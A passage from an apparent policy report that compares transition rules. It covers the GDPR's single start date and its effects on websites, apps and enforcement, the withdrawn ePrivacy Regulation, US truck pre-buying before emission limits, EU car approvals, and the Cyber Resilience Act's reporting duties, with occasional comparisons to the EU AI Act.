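Anyone who used the client relief had to take the first step towards compliance, as makers of old medical devices later had to do to keep their extension. ESMA announced in *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (20 June 2018) that many more clients and issuers now had codes and that it would not extend the relief. The relief expired in early July, and from then on a company without a code could not trade through an EU investment firm.

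## GDPR: one date for everyone, including data processing already under way

Unlike a share trade, a customer database stays in use for years. When the EU replaced its data protection law in 2016, legislators set the same deadline for new processing and for processing that firms had begun under the old law. Processing means anything a firm does with personal data, including storing it.

### Why launching early gained nothing

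The GDPR entered into force on 24 May 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018, according to the European Commission's *Stronger protection, new opportunities* (2018). The duties, the authorities' powers and fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, all started on that later date. Under Recital 171, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, firms should bring processing already under way into line within the same two years.

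The earlier law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), was more lenient. Member states had until 24 October 1998 to write it into national law. Article 32 (in the copy on Better Regulation) then gave existing processing another three years, and governments could give paper files until 2007. A company with a customer database in 1998 could therefore run it under the pre-directive rules until 2001, while a new competitor had to comply at once.

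Under recital 171, a firm that launched a service in April 2018 had to comply in May like everyone else. In the first section's invented example, rushing a launch under such a rule wastes €120,000. A firm that collected a million email addresses in early 2018 also needed a legal basis under the new law to keep them after May. It could rely on earlier consent only if that consent met the new standard.

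Commission decisions and authorisations under the old directive stayed valid until replaced. For example, firms could use the Commission's old standard contracts for sending data abroad until December 2022. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before a firm starts high-risk processing, which is its nearest counterpart to the AI Act's conformity assessment. In 2017 the national authorities' joint guidance required one for existing processing only if the risks had changed. Existing processing therefore largely avoided this assessment, but it still had to meet the rules on consent, security and people's rights.

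The design left firms with a reason to wait. In the same invented example, a firm that complied in May 2018 instead of May 2016 saved two annual payments of €50,000 and about €25,000 in interest.

### What websites did in May 2018

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 sites in all. They scanned the sites at least monthly from January to October 2018 and used archived copies to look back to 2016. Half of the sites updated their privacy policies in the month before the deadline. About 15 per cent had not changed theirs since legislators adopted the law.

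The late updates are weak evidence of procrastination, because a firm may prepare for a year and still publish its new policy on the day the new rights begin. Stronger evidence is that 931 of the 1,281 sites that had no privacy policy in January still had none at the end of May. The 1995 directive had already required firms to inform people about their data, so many of these sites were probably breaking the old law too.

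For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing as a French user, and recorded which outside technology vendors each site contacted. These vendors sell advertising, measure audiences or host videos, and often receive data that identifies the visitor.

| Measure | Before 25 May 2018 | Soon after | Late 2018 |
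|---|---|---|---|
| Popular EU sites with a privacy policy | 79.6% | 84.5% | About 1 point higher |
| Popular EU sites with a cookie notice | 46.1% | 62.1% | About 1 point higher |
| Links between sites and vendors (before = 100) | 100 | 85 | About 100 |
| Links to advertising vendors (before = 100) | 100 | 76 | 94 |

Three-quarters of the drop in vendors came within two days of the deadline. Sites could evidently cut a vendor overnight, so they had no reason to give up the income any earlier. By the end of the year, the number of vendors was back where it had started. Sites may have concluded that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry. But the use of vendors had been growing for over a decade, which could explain part of the rebound. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of websites for comparison, so they could not separate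 the two explanations. The advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, did not fully recover.

Degeling and colleagues found no significant change in tracking. Sites used an average of 3.5 tracking services in January, and only 37 sites had begun to wait for explicit consent before tracking. The two studies used different samples and definitions of a tracker, but both suggest that the lasting change was mostly in what sites told visitors.

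Cookie notices show how much the threat of fines mattered. The consent rule for cookies comes from a 2009 amendment to a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, so sites had had years to add a notice. Yet the share of sites with a notice rose 16 percentage points in the five months before GDPR fines became possible.

### Facebook's new contracts

Facebook prepared for the deadline by reducing the number of people the law would protect. The GDPR covers processing by a company's EU establishment wherever the users live. All Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish company, so the law would have protected almost 1.9 billion users.

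In April 2018, Facebook confirmed that new terms would leave only Europeans under contract with its Irish company (Ingram, 2018, *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach*). About 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America moved to the American company. They could no longer complain to Ireland's data protection authority or sue in Irish courts, and they came under looser American privacy law, which gives less protection to data such as browsing history. The maximum fine didn't change, because it depends on worldwide turnover, but Facebook could now be fined over its treatment of far fewer people.

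Facebook replied that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere and that EU law required specific wording in its notices. Mark Zuckerberg had said the company would follow the law globally "in spirit", but he did not commit to it as the standard. LinkedIn made a similar change on 8 May and also promised equal protection. Users outside Europe could not enforce either promise under the GDPR.

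The two-year transition let both companies finish the move before the duties started, but they could also have moved in 2019, after a year of being subject to those duties. They exploited the law's geographical limit, which a different order of dates would not have changed.

### The app market

Apps are a better test of whether firms rushed products out. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. Until mid-2017, developers released about 200,000 new apps a quarter on Google's store and a similar number on Apple's. A rush to beat the deadline would have increased releases, but they fell on both stores as it approached and had halved by late 2018.

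This fits a single deadline for old and new apps. An app earns money over several years, so developers who knew the law would soon cover both had less reason to launch even before it applied. Existing apps could keep earning until the last day. Janßen and colleagues expected such apps to leave in a burst when the law took effect, and they did. About 100,000 apps had disappeared in a typical quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. Over the year around the deadline, 1.4 million apps left the store.

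The researchers found apps through Google's suggestions of similar apps, which picked up only 44 per cent of new apps in the quarter they were released. Without a correction, the data would have understated releases in recent quarters. The researchers therefore compared apps from different quarters at the same age, and estimated that releases fell by 47 per cent after the GDPR began to apply.

The study had no control group, because the law seems to have affected developers everywhere. In the year after the deadline, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 per cent of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. These similar rates could mean that the law affected developers worldwide, or that something else caused the disappearances.

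Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the Play Store shrank because Google tightened its automatic review, which removed copycat and low-quality apps, and purged outdated ones. The store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March, eight weeks before the deadline, and about half a million more by the end of April. Apple's store had no similar drop that spring.

The purge is the weaker explanation, because the technical standards that Google announced in December 2017 applied only to new apps and updates. Stricter review is more plausible, because thousands of developers are unlikely to withdraw their apps on the same day, while a platform can remove that many at once. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's privacy crackdowns came long before or long after the deadline, and that apps asking for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to disappear. But stricter review might also have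 removed those apps first.

The GDPR probably caused some of the exits, but a third of all apps is too many to attribute to it alone. The fall in releases is better supported because it appeared on both stores. In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built.

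### Slow enforcement across borders

All the fines were legally possible from the first day, but Slovenia's authority could not impose them until January 2023, when the national law it needed took effect. A larger problem was the system for companies that operate in several countries. The authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads the case, and authorities in other countries can object to its draft decision. For many of the largest technology companies, the lead authority is Ireland's.

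On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed four complaints accusing Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to consent. The French authority handled the Google complaint itself, because it found that Google's Irish company did not yet decide how the data were used, and it fined Google within eight months. The other three complaints went to the Irish authority, which announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

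| Date | Lead authority | Company | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | France | Google | €50 million |
| December 2020 | Ireland | Twitter | €450,000 |
| July 2021 | Luxembourg | Amazon | €746 million |
| September 2021 | Ireland | WhatsApp | €225 million |
| January 2023 | Ireland | Facebook and Instagram | €390 million |
| May 2023 | Ireland | Facebook's parent, Meta | €1.2 billion |

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in September 2021 that 98 per cent of 164 significant cross-border cases in Ireland were still unresolved. Lack of money was part of the reason across the EU. In a 2020 survey cited by Johnson and colleagues, 21 of 30 national authorities said they had too few staff and resources. Disagreement between authorities also caused delays. Ireland first proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, and the other authorities made it impose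 €225 million. In 2025 legislators set time limits for cross-border investigations, which apply from April 2027.

Slow enforcement is still better than a late start for penalties. WhatsApp's 2021 fine concerned what it had told users in 2018, and Ireland could impose it because the penalties had applied from the start. A firm that used a banned AI system in early 2025 and then stopped probably can't be fined for it. But a firm that expects a fine to take five years may reasonably prefer to keep the income in the meantime.

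### The ePrivacy Regulation that never arrived

The European Commission's *Regulation on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2017), proposed in January 2017, would have replaced the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 and applied from 25 May 2018, the same day as the GDPR. Browsers would have had to offer a setting that blocks tracking by third parties and require users to choose a setting during installation. Browsers already installed would have had a legacy exemption until their next update, or until 25 August 2018 at the latest, three months after the regulation was due to apply.

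The Commission allowed sixteen months for the whole ePrivacy Regulation procedure. Parliament was ready to negotiate in October 2017, but the Council took until February 2021 and eight rotating presidencies to agree its position, according to *Data retention, location data, cookie banners* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Negotiators were still meeting in March 2022, according to the timeline in Patrick Breyer's *ePrivacy Regulation*.

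In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated, according to Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability*. In *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025), EDRi blames advertising and telecoms companies, and governments that invoked national security. Reuters also reports intense industry lobbying in *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy* (2025). Industry had opposed parts of the plan from the start. In the Commission's 2016 consultation, only 36 per cent of industry respondents wanted to extend the rules to new communication services, compared with 76 per cent of citizens and civil society groups.

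The old directive and the national laws based on it therefore remain in force, as CMS's *ePrivacy newsletter February 2025* (2025) notes. In 2017 their rule on the confidentiality of messages covered telephone companies but generally not WhatsApp, Skype or web-based email. The GDPR protected the personal data in messages sent through these services, but no EU-wide rule specifically barred the services from analysing message content without consent, so the messages had weaker protection than texts. A separate law, the EU's telecoms code, closed this gap in December 2020 by widening the definition of a communications service.

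No law has replaced the browser setting, so each website still asks separately for consent. Many sites had long ignored the duty to ask under the old rule. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) cites a four-year study in which 49 per cent of websites set cookies before getting consent, and the share of sites breaking the rule did not fall.

The failure had one unexpected benefit, which was that France could penalize Google and Amazon over cookies without waiting for Ireland or Luxembourg. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson and colleagues describe these as GDPR penalties, but they rested on the French law implementing the ePrivacy Directive, which has no system of lead authorities. The withdrawn proposal would have brought cookies under the GDPR's system, and the cases might then have had to wait for those countries' regulators.

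### What the single date cost

Only some of the GDPR's costs come from applying it to existing processing. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, because of apps that developers never launched. An exemption for old apps would not have prevented this loss and might have made it worse, because new apps would have had to compete with exempt ones.

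The exits are a drawback of the single date, since an exemption would have let old apps stay. Even if the GDPR caused all of them, the apps that left had accounted for only about 3 per cent of usage. The exits still hurt any developer who lost a business, and compliance costs weigh most on small firms because legal fees don't fall with turnover.

It is harder to tell how far the single date was responsible for market concentration. Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and a week after the deadline concentration had risen by 17 per cent, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, a study of more than 110,000 websites over 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it. Johnson and colleagues found that overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, though advertising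 remained 6 per cent more concentrated. An exemption for existing processing would have spared the small vendors that sites dropped in May. But it would also have protected the companies with the most data, and newcomers would have faced stricter rules than Google.

A single date was also easier to set for the GDPR than it would be for high-risk AI, because firms needed no harmonised standards or notified bodies to comply, and most data protection authorities had existed for decades.

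Without exempting anyone, legislators could have reduced the last-minute rush by starting the GDPR's record-keeping duty in May 2017. Most firms must keep a record of what data they process and why, so they would have had to begin work a year earlier, much as the 2024 application deadline made manufacturers of old medical devices begin theirs. But the authorities would have had trouble checking the records, since most authorities could not keep up with the complaints that came later.

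## Truck emission limits: how many purchases were brought forward

The GDPR covered old databases as well as new ones, so firms gained nothing by starting early. US emission limits for heavy trucks, by contrast, apply only to engines built from a certain date, and under federal law a truck with an older engine never has to meet them.

Pre-buying is easier to measure for trucks than for most products because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopts each limit years in advance, the equipment needed to meet it raises the price of a truck, and monthly sales figures go back decades. If buyers rush to get trucks built to the old standard, sales should rise before the new limit takes effect and fall afterward.

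### Three limits and what they cost

| Limit | What it required | Main new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, in practice October 2002 | Less nitrogen oxide and unburnt fuel | Recirculation of exhaust gas |
| 2007 | Nine-tenths less soot; a nitrogen oxide limit phased in until 2010 | Soot filter |
| 2010 | The full nitrogen oxide limit for every new engine | Catalyst that needs a special fluid |

The 2004 limit started early because of a court settlement. Most engine makers had sold engines that emitted too much nitrogen oxide at certain driving speeds, and they agreed to meet the new limit from October 2002.

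The 2007 limit was the most expensive of the three for manufacturers. When preparing the limit, the EPA forecast that it would add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on a vehicle that could cost well over $100,000. Some analysts openly advised haulage firms to buy early.

### The estimate of 31,164 trucks

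*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) assumes that a haulage firm buys a truck if the freight income it expects, minus running costs and discounted for interest, at least covers the price. When an emission limit raises the price, firms buy fewer trucks, and freight rates rise until a new truck pays for itself again. In the model, each extra dollar on the price raises a truck's yearly income by r/(1 − e^(−rT)) dollars, where r is the interest rate and T the truck's life in years. At 7 per cent and 15 years, a $10,000 surcharge raises income by about $1,080 a year. A firm that bought just before the limit took effect earns that extra income without having paid the surcharge.

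Firms that expect this buy trucks early, until the surplus lowers freight rates enough to cancel the later gain. The model therefore predicts that sales will rise before the limits take effect and fall by the same amount afterwards, in addition to the ordinary effect of a higher price.

To test this, the two economists used monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class, from 1991 to 2015. They found no suitable comparison market, because Canada adopted the same limit at the same time, Mexico followed a model year later, and car sales respond differently to the economy. So they estimated normal truck sales from economic output, the oil price, the season and an adjustment for each calendar year, and checked how far actual sales departed from the estimate.

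They date the limit's effect to July 2007. In each of the seven months before, firms bought 4,452 more trucks than estimated, and in each of the seven months after, they bought 5,226 fewer. The difference between the two figures is not statistically significant, which fits firms buying trucks earlier rather than buying fewer overall. The increase before the limit totals 31,164 trucks, a little more than two months of average sales. *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (2018), the journal version, gives the same total.

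The total is uncertain because it depends heavily on the length of the window. The same method gives about 11,000 trucks if the window is five months instead of seven, and about 44,000 if it is six. The economists suspect that the oil price explains this variation, since it rose by 66 per cent in 2007 and its effect is hard to separate from that of the limit.

A truck bought early pollutes more than the compliant one the firm would have bought later, but the glut of trucks also pushes some of the oldest and dirtiest off the road. In the journal version, the economists estimate the damage from early buying at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. At the $7 million to $10 million that US agencies typically assign to preventing a death, $118 million is equivalent to 12 to 17 deaths. The EPA expected the 2007 standards to prevent 8,300 deaths a year, so early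 buying offset only a tiny part of the benefit.

*A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, compares the EPA's forecasts with actual emissions in 2022. It too finds that early buying made little difference, although by then the trucks bought early were about 15 years old and many were probably no longer in use. The EPA's largest error was to expect firms to scrap old trucks sooner than they did. The lifetime exemption for all old trucks seems to have mattered more than the extra trucks that firms bought to benefit from it.

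### The earlier limit

Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, studied the limit that took effect in October 2002. Using US and Canadian figures from 1992 to 2003, they found that heavy truck production was 20 to 23 per cent higher in the six months before that date. They suggest that early buying might be the cause.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins saw no similarly strong effect in their sales data around 1998, 2002 or 2010. They think buyers reacted most to the 2007 limit because it cost the most and relied on equipment that many haulage firms had never used.

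### The dispute over the evidence

While the EPA was preparing its next limits, truck makers warned that early buying would make factories hire workers and then lay them off. Three environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists, paid the consultancy ERM to examine this. The resulting study, *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022), compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the limits did not cover. It found no rise and fall in manufacturing jobs around any of the four limits it examined.

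Their sales results are more mixed. In the second half of 2006, sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38 per cent higher than predicted. Freeman and colleagues attribute the rise to other causes because no significant fall followed in the first half of 2007. For Class 8 trucks alone the rise was 49 per cent, and two of the four versions of their test show a rise followed by a fall. NRDC nevertheless calls early buying a "myth" in *Setting the Record Straight on Clean Truck Standards*. Kenny Vieth of the market research firm ACT Research dismissed the ERM finding as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022).

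ACT had done its own study for the truck industry, which had also paid for one by the consultancy NERA in 2008. The EPA commissioned another in 2021. Freeman and colleagues describe all three, and their estimates for the 2007 limit differ enormously:

| Study | Who paid or employed the researchers | Assumed start | Before the start | After the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERA | Truck industry | January 2007 | 119,000 more over 24 months | 183,000 fewer over 24 months |
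| ACT | Truck industry | April 2007 | 147,000 more over 21 months | Assumed equal to the rise |
| EPA's consultants | EPA | January 2007 | No rise | 15% fewer over 6 months |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | Environmental Defense Fund | July 2007 | 31,164 more over 7 months | About 36,600 fewer over 7 months |
| Freeman and colleagues | Three environmental groups | January 2007 | 49% more over 6 months | No significant fall |

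All the figures are for Class 8 trucks, except that ACT's also include two lighter classes.

The jobs result is consistent with early buying, because hiring and training are expensive and factories can meet a temporary rush with overtime. Truck makers' employment typically changed by 2 per cent from month to month, while their production changed by 14 per cent. The jobs result also weakens the industry's forecast of layoffs.

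Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins count the first half of 2007 as part of the rush, while the EPA's consultants count it as part of the slump. Sales in those six months were about 87,300 Class 8 trucks, or 14,550 a month, which is almost exactly the long-run average. The two economists adjusted for each calendar year, so they largely compared these months with the rest of 2007, when sales were lower. The consultants made no such adjustment and compared them with the sales they would expect given the state of the economy. Both findings can be correct, but a yearly adjustment also hides any surge that lasted through most of 2006, so the economists' estimate of 31,164 may be too low.

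The cause of the slump is disputed. Cooke (2022), in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic* for the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that truck sales usually fall before a recession, and one began at the end of 2007. He attributes the earlier surge to firms replacing an unusually old fleet after a credit squeeze. Adjusting for economic output would not remove either effect. Comparing trucks with cars doesn't solve the problem either, because households buy most cars and react to the economy at different times from haulage firms.

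The findings for 2002 also conflict. Freeman and colleagues found production and sales significantly below prediction, while Lam and Bausell found that production rose in the same six months. Trucks may have been recovering from their own slump while still lagging behind cars, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Haulage firms very probably brought forward purchases of tens of thousands of trucks before 2007. The industry's higher totals are weak because NERA compared actual sales with a steady 2 per cent annual increase, and so counted the whole business cycle as an effect of the rule. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins are more credible, partly because they worked for an environmental group, which had no obvious interest in finding that a clean-air rule had side effects.

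### Before the 2027 limits

In January 2023 the EPA published limits for model year 2027 that cut nitrogen oxides by more than 80 per cent. *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that ACT expected the limits to add $25,000 to the price of a truck, two-thirds of it for longer compulsory warranties. The haulier Foodliner had started replacing trucks early three years before, and Pilot Company ordered more for 2026 so that it could buy fewer in 2027. Managers at both companies mentioned the risk of problems with new technology.

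Fisher (2026) reports in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* that truck makers had sold all their remaining 2026 production slots by September. Limited factory capacity had ended the rush to buy four months before the deadline.

In July the EPA proposed keeping the rule's numerical limits (Guillén and Anchondo 2026, *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*) but dropping its longer warranties (Wolfe 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*). It also proposed that engines should no longer lose power when the exhaust fluid runs out. Environmental groups object that this removes the main way of making drivers refill it (NRDC 2026, *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027*). They calculate that if only 2 per cent of trucks ran without the fluid, the harm to health by 2055 would be $270 billion to $610 billion.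 This estimate comes from opponents of the proposal and rests on an assumed percentage, but it is more than two thousand times the damage attributed to early buying in 2007.

Buyers who don't know what a rule will require may also wait. In October 2026, orders were about half the usual level because fleets could not tell what a 2027 truck would cost (Heavy Duty Trucking, *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders*, 2026). In November they reached a record 57,100 by ACT's count (Lockridge, *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November*, 2026), although the EPA had still not settled the rule. Because the 2026 production slots were gone, most of these orders were probably for 2027 trucks. *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon* (De Lombaerde, 2026) attributes the rebound to strong freight rates and pent-up demand.

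### How the EU ends the sale of old car designs

US limits exempt trucks built before they take effect, but not later trucks of the same design. The European Union gives existing car designs a little more time. A national authority must approve each new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, and the EU applies a new emission limit first to new types and later to every new car.

For ordinary cars, the Euro 6 limits applied to new types from 1 September 2014 and to all new cars from 1 September 2015. A carmaker that got approval for a Euro 5 design in August 2014 could therefore sell it for about a year. After that, authorities refused to register new cars of that design, apart from a limited number already in stock, but cars already on the road stayed legal.

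An end date for old designs limits how much firms can gain from a rush, but doesn't prevent one. In September 2017 the EU introduced a stricter laboratory test for new types of car, and in September 2018 it extended the test to all new cars. Registrations in August 2018 were almost a third higher than a year earlier, and in September they were almost a quarter lower. Dealers had hurried to sell their old stock, but manufacturers could not keep adding to it.

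The AI Act has no second date after which every new private customer must get a compliant system. If it had followed the rule for cars, the provider of a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could have kept signing up customers for the original version for perhaps another year, and would then have had to give each new customer a compliant one.

### Why AI systems differ from trucks

A haulage firm that buys early gets one exempt truck for each truck it pays for. It needs a production slot, and it buys fewer trucks later, which largely offsets the early purchases. Under the AI Act's single-unit rule, one sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later sales of the same system, so sales need not fall afterwards, and a statistician looking for a spike in sales could miss the effect completely. The estimate of 31,164 trucks is therefore evidence that firms respond to a known date, but it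 can't be used to predict how many AI systems will escape the rules.

The two cases also differ in who gains from rushing. A truck buyer avoids the surcharge, while the seller of an AI system avoids most of the compliance costs and decides when to launch.

The exemption for trucks is stronger in one respect. A truck bought in 2006 could keep hauling freight for years with only ordinary repairs, whereas an AI system can lose its exemption through an update.

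## The Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties first, old products included

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, such as routers, baby monitors and password managers. Makers don't have to redesign products they sold before those rules start, but since September 2026 they have had to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in one of them.

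### The calendar

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), entered into force on 10 December 2024. Article 71 sets three dates of application.

| Date | What starts to bind |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
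| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including the security requirements and conformity assessment |

As in the AI Act, the rules on assessors start before the testing duties. Unusually, the reporting duties start fifteen months before the testing duties. In the preamble, partly reproduced in Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, legislators explain that firms need time to adapt but give no reason for making reporting an exception. A likely reason is that a report needs neither a harmonised standard nor an assessor.

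Fines for failing to report probably start later than the duty to report. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) notes that the article on penalties does not start early, though no authority has confirmed this reading. If it is right, the maximum fine of €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, applies only from December 2027. The articles on market surveillance do not start early either. A maker that fails to report an attack in 2026 therefore seems to risk as little under the Cyber Resilience Act as a firm that used a banned AI system in early 2025 risked under the AI Act.

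### What makers have to report

A maker must report a vulnerability once it learns of reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission. It must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker planting malicious code in the maker's updates.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in the early warning the maker only has to say that it has a reportable event and name the member states where the product is available.

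The maker files once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team of one member state, usually the state where the maker has its main establishment. That team alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale and shares some information with market surveillance authorities. The maker must also inform affected users.

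### What Article 69 does with old products

Under Article 69(2), a product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the Act's requirements only if it undergoes a substantial modification from that date on. This exemption does not expire, but it is narrower than the AI Act's because it applies to individual items, like the one in the toy rules. A router must therefore comply if its maker first supplies it in January 2028, even if the maker has sold identical ones since 2025. That test is harder to apply to downloadable software, which has no physical copies.

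Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of an old router can also usually fix its security flaws without triggering the full requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification much as the AI Act does, but according to its preamble, security updates that only reduce risk generally don't count. The provider of an exempt hiring tool has no such assurance under the AI Act when it retrains the model to correct bias.

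Article 69(3) then lifts the exemption for the reporting duty, which covers every product within the Act's scope, with no age limit. The trade press article *CRA-Meldepflicht* (2026) reminds engineering firms that this includes machines their customers have had for a long time.

Most connected products in use in 2028 will probably date from before the cut-off, and without Article 69(3) authorities would learn about failures in them only by chance or through other laws. ENISA can also use the reports to propose sweeps, in which authorities from several countries inspect one category of product at the same time. By December 2027 inspectors should have fifteen months of information about what attackers exploit.

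But a report doesn't oblige the maker to repair anything, because old products are exempt from the duty to provide free security updates. If attackers are hijacking a camera sold in 2019, its maker can comply with the Act by reporting this and advising owners to unplug the camera. If the maker never offers a fix or a workaround, the final report seems never to fall due.

The duty also covers only attacks the maker knows about. The Act doesn't require makers to test or monitor their old products, so a firm that doesn't look for attacks has less to report. Makers of old medical devices, by contrast, had to monitor them as soon as the new device rules applied. But if a customer or independent researcher tells a maker about an attack, the maker can't claim it didn't know.

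Makers also don't have to report attacks they already knew about before 11 September 2026. ENISA attributes this exemption to Commission guidance, and ComplexDiscovery notes that it isn't in the law. A maker that learned of an attack on 10 September therefore doesn't have to report it under the Act, but one that learned of it on 12 September does, no matter how old the flaw is.

Authorities can act against a dangerous consumer product under general product safety law. Article 57 of the Act also lets them order the recall of a product that complies with the Act but still poses a significant security risk and endangers, for example, people's health. It is unclear whether this power extends to products that never had to comply.

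### A home camera first sold in 2026

Suppose that in March 2026 a firm launches an internet-connected home security camera that uses AI to tell people from pets. The table shows the maker's duties under the Act for a camera sold at launch and for one of the same model that reaches the market in January 2028.

| Year | Camera sold in March 2026 | Same model sold in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Reporting from 11 September | Not yet on sale |
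| 2027 | Reporting | Not yet on sale |
| 2028 | Reporting | Reporting, security requirements, conformity assessment before sale, free security updates |
| 2029 to 2032 | Reporting | Reporting, free security updates |
| 2033 onwards | Reporting | Reporting; updates only if the maker set a longer support period |

The updates last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The security requirements include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale.

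The camera also had to meet some security rules in 2026. Since August 2025, EU radio equipment law has required internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and personal data. The Commission had delayed the requirement by a year because the standards were late.

The Act lists security cameras among its "important" products. Their makers may assess them in-house only if they follow harmonised standards or an equivalent scheme. If neither is available, every camera maker would need a notified body to do the assessment, so late standards could produce a queue like the one that formed for medical devices.

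None of these duties covers how well the AI works. A camera that often mistakes a resident for a burglar can still be secure. If the camera also recognises faces, and that function counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the sale in March 2026 would exempt the function in later units too. The camera sold in January 2028 could then have to meet security requirements even though its face recognition never went through the AI Act's assessment.

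If the maker adds face recognition in 2028 to cameras already in people's homes, the update probably changes the cameras' intended purpose and brings them under the security requirements. The same update in November 2027 would not bring them under those requirements, so the cut-off gives makers some reason to release major updates before it, though not to launch new models early.

### The first twelve weeks of reporting

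The platform opened unfinished on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. ComplexDiscovery reports that it had no published web address six days earlier. At launch it couldn't take voluntary reports, for example from researchers, although ENISA's tender, worth up to €11 million over four years, had asked for this. Makers can't connect their own software to the platform. They must fill in a form, available only in English, and wait if the platform is down.

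The reminder clock also shows the second report as due 48 hours after the early warning, although the law allows 72 hours from when the maker became aware. A maker that learns of an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday and files the early warning an hour later will see a deadline of 10 a.m. on Wednesday, when the real one is 9 a.m. on Thursday. The error is legally harmless, but it is larger the sooner a maker files the early warning.

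Member states were better prepared for the reporting duties than they are for the AI Act. All 27 had a team ready to receive reports a week before the duties began, probably because such teams already existed under earlier cybersecurity law. The rules on assessors started less smoothly. In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), the German government asked for its implementing bill to be treated as urgent to avoid infringement proceedings. The upper house cleared the bill on 12 June, according to a Bundestag notice, one day after the rules on assessors began to apply, and the lower house had not yet passed it.

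As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the number of reports. Some had probably arrived by 15 October, because ENISA's guidance of that date added answers for makers that had filed by mistake and for those that ENISA had contacted after they filed. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities gives a rough idea of how many to expect. It had 1,695 entries in early September, almost five years after it began, and had gained 19 in the previous ten days. In twelve weeks it would gain about 80 entries at its average rate and about 160 at the recent one. The EU total could differ a lot, because makers also report incidents and several makers may each report the same faulty component.

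The public will have to wait for better figures, because reports don't go into a public register and ENISA has until September 2028 to submit its first report on trends. The Commission's review of the platform is due the same month, nine months after the security requirements start.

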